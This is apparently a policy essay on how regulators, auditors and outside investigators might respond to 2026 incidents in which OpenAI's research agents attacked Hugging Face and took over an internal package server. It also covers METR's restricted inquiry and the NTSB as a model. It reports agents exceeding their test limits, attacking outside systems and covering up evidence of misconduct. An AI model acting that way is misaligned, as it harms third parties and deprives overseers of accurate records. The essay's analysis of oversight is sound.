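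By 6 December, the Commission had not opened formal investigations of OpenAI or Anthropic. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that investigations of both companies could begin in December or slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only requested information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had also asked whether the breaches had affected any organisations based in the EU.

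Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Under this theory, the test was lawful research and the violation was the company's inadequate assessment of its dangers, so the exemption might not apply. This resembles a negligence claim. The Act allows fines for violations committed "intentionally or negligently", so the Commission would not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI meant the agents to attack.

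Timing is another difficulty. The breaches that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July took place before 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to enforce duties that already applied, so the companies could dispute a fine for them. They would have a weaker defence if they had given the Commission incorrect or misleading answers in the autumn, which the Act also punishes.

The Commission may also have too few staff to examine the evidence. When enforcement began, the AI Office had 145 employees, 38 of them in its AI safety team, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. It hoped to hire another 38, subject to the 2027 budget.

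### The FTC and Congress

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate AI companies under its existing power over unfair or deceptive business practices, without a specific AI law. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

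A practice is deceptive if it misleads reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it is likely to cause them substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. A deception case might rely on safety promises that a developer made to customers and broke during testing. An unfairness case would be closer to Hugging Face's complaint, since nobody there could have avoided a test they didn't know about. But the agency would have to show an injury to consumers, and Hugging Face is a company. Neither kind of case depends on whether the model was on sale.

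The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of this kind. It can obtain an order requiring the company to change its practices, and fine the company for breaking that order. Its data-security orders have often required 20 years of regular outside assessments.

Congressional committees can also issue subpoenas. Senator Josh Hawley told OpenAI that a Senate subcommittee planned to investigate the breach, and sent the company 16 questions to answer by 1 October (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). Before the November elections, House Democrats were preparing to create a select committee on AI with subpoena power if they won the chamber. Members of Congress can question executives in public about who approved a restart, but they are less suited to reviewing more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions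 of words long.

### Auditors by 31 December

The White House announced on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline implements voluntary commitments that the companies signed with President Trump in September.

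The companies must choose auditors a month before the minimum standards for their internal controls are due, on 31 January 2027. A company that misses the deadline would be breaking a public promise rather than a law, but the FTC could treat the broken promise as deceptive if customers had relied on it.

An auditor checks whether a company's safeguards exist and work, while an accident investigator works out how they failed. A thorough auditor could have found, before any misuse, that OpenAI's agents shared a login. But an auditor hired to review this year's controls may have no mandate to find out why staff let a run continue on 27 June.

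Companies that choose and pay their own auditors may also prefer lenient ones. After the accounting scandals at Enron and other firms, Congress put auditors of listed companies under a public oversight board in 2002. California is taking a step in that direction. LaCasse reports that a new law, AB 1405, requires the state to set up a registry of AI auditors by January 2029. Another new law, SB 813, calls for independent organisations to assess new frontier models released on the market. This seems to leave out research models that a company never intends to release.

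### What METR asked for and what OpenAI allowed

In late July, METR called on AI companies to log incidents in which agents act against their developers' or users' intentions, and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. METR had documented 44 such incidents at four companies in a May report, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It wanted investigators to find out what had caused the misconduct, whether particular training runs had encouraged it and whether the planned fixes would work.

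The inquiry at OpenAI began on 29 July and fell well short of this.

| What METR wanted investigators to have | What OpenAI provided |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind most of the attack |
| Complete transcripts | About 285 at first, and about 1,300 by the third visit |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
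| Searches of the training data | None; the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |
| A judgement on the planned fixes | None; also out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days at OpenAI's offices |

OpenAI relaxed some of its limits. It had planned a single two-day visit, but invited the investigators back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. It also raised the limit on how fast they could process the material. The investigators substantially expanded and revised their findings each time, but they could do so only because OpenAI chose to invite them back.

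The choice of questions matters more than the number of days. OpenAI set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warning in late May. OpenAI and the outside investigators agreed on seven questions, all about the models, their instructions and behaviour, or the test. OpenAI asked for the question on whether ExploitGym had contributed to the misconduct, which was fair and produced a useful answer. But the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its own investigation were out of scope, so the investigators could not examine the company's part in what happened.

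OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the terms. It also suggested changes to emphasis and tone. As a check on the removals, the investigators stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

METR took no payment for the work, but the investigators used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to run its models for the analysis. They also worried that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outside investigators. They admit that this worry affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

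A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* praised the investigators but objected to OpenAI taking credit for an independent inquiry on such restrictive terms. The reader proposed legally requiring companies to accept outside investigators after sufficiently severe incidents.

### An investigator with its own powers

The reader took the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, as a model. It can subpoena documents and witnesses, decides what to examine and publishes its own findings. Manufacturers and airlines supply experts because they know the equipment best, but they do not control the report.

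In January 2024, a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX in flight. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated even though nobody died, whereas California's SB 53 generally requires somebody to be hurt. When Boeing later shared details of the investigation with journalists without permission, the NTSB cut off the company's access to the investigators' information. In OpenAI's case, by contrast, the company controlled the investigators' access.

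The Boeing case also shows that a subpoena cannot recover missing records. Investigators wanted the records of the work in which someone removed the panel, but Boeing could not find any. Investigators of an AI incident would face the same problem if the developer had not kept its logs or if agents had altered them. METR argued in October that developers should protect the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misconduct.

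The United States has tried something similar for hacking. In 2022, the Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, made up of officials and industry experts. The board had no subpoena power, but after a Chinese group broke into Microsoft's email service in 2023, it published a report that severely criticized the company's security culture. Microsoft had published an inaccurate explanation of the intrusion and corrected it only after repeated questions from the board. The department dismissed all the board's members in January 2025, while they were investigating another intrusion. A permanent body for AI would therefore need to be established by statute and have powers to collect evidence.

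It should also study near misses. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that aviation, healthcare and industry collect data on near misses as well as accidents, which lets investigators find patterns before the next accident. The agents' takeover of OpenAI's package server on 5 July was a near miss. If OpenAI had been required to report it at once, an outsider might have questioned the restart two days later. SB 53's 15-day deadline would have been too late, because the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July.

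### Penalties and disclosure

Regulators' penalties, like lawsuits, can discourage disclosure. Anthropic had no legal duty to search its old records, but it did so and published what it found. By December, it had received an FTC subpoena and was likely to face a formal EU investigation. The two companies that reportedly face such investigations have also published the longest accounts. Another developer could reasonably conclude that it is safer to search its records less thoroughly and publish less.

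On the other hand, a company that writes the only record of its own failure can decide what to leave out. OpenAI's first public statement did not mention the takeover of its package server, and the company still has not said who approved the restart. Unless an outside body can compel answers, the public depends on companies to disclose the facts that would damage them most.

Penalties for hiding an incident can encourage disclosure if they are large enough. In a hypothetical case, disclosing an incident would cost a developer $5 million in fines and claims, and a hidden incident would have a 10% chance of coming to light. Staying silent would then have an expected cost of only $500,000. To make disclosure cheaper, the extra penalty for hiding the incident would have to exceed $45 million, because 10% of $50 million is $5 million. SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation is far too low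 for that. The EU's maximum for a company with $20 billion in annual sales would be $600 million, which is large enough, but it would apply only if the Act required a report.

A higher chance of discovery reduces the penalty needed. If that chance rose to 50%, an extra penalty of just over $5 million would be enough. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic reached in July had noticed the intrusion, so the chance of discovery without the developer's help may be low. Investigators with access to the records and employees with whistleblower protection could both raise it.

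If a law is lenient toward developers who report incidents promptly, it should reduce their fines but not the compensation they owe victims, because Hugging Face's costs are the same whether or not OpenAI was candid. The law would also have to require developers to keep and search their test records.

An independent investigating body would make leniency towards companies that disclose incidents easier to accept. The body could establish the facts itself, so regulators would no longer have to choose between punishing a company for its candour and believing its account. Independent experts are scarce, but the body could use the companies' own experts, as the NTSB does, if it kept control of the questions, the evidence and the final report.
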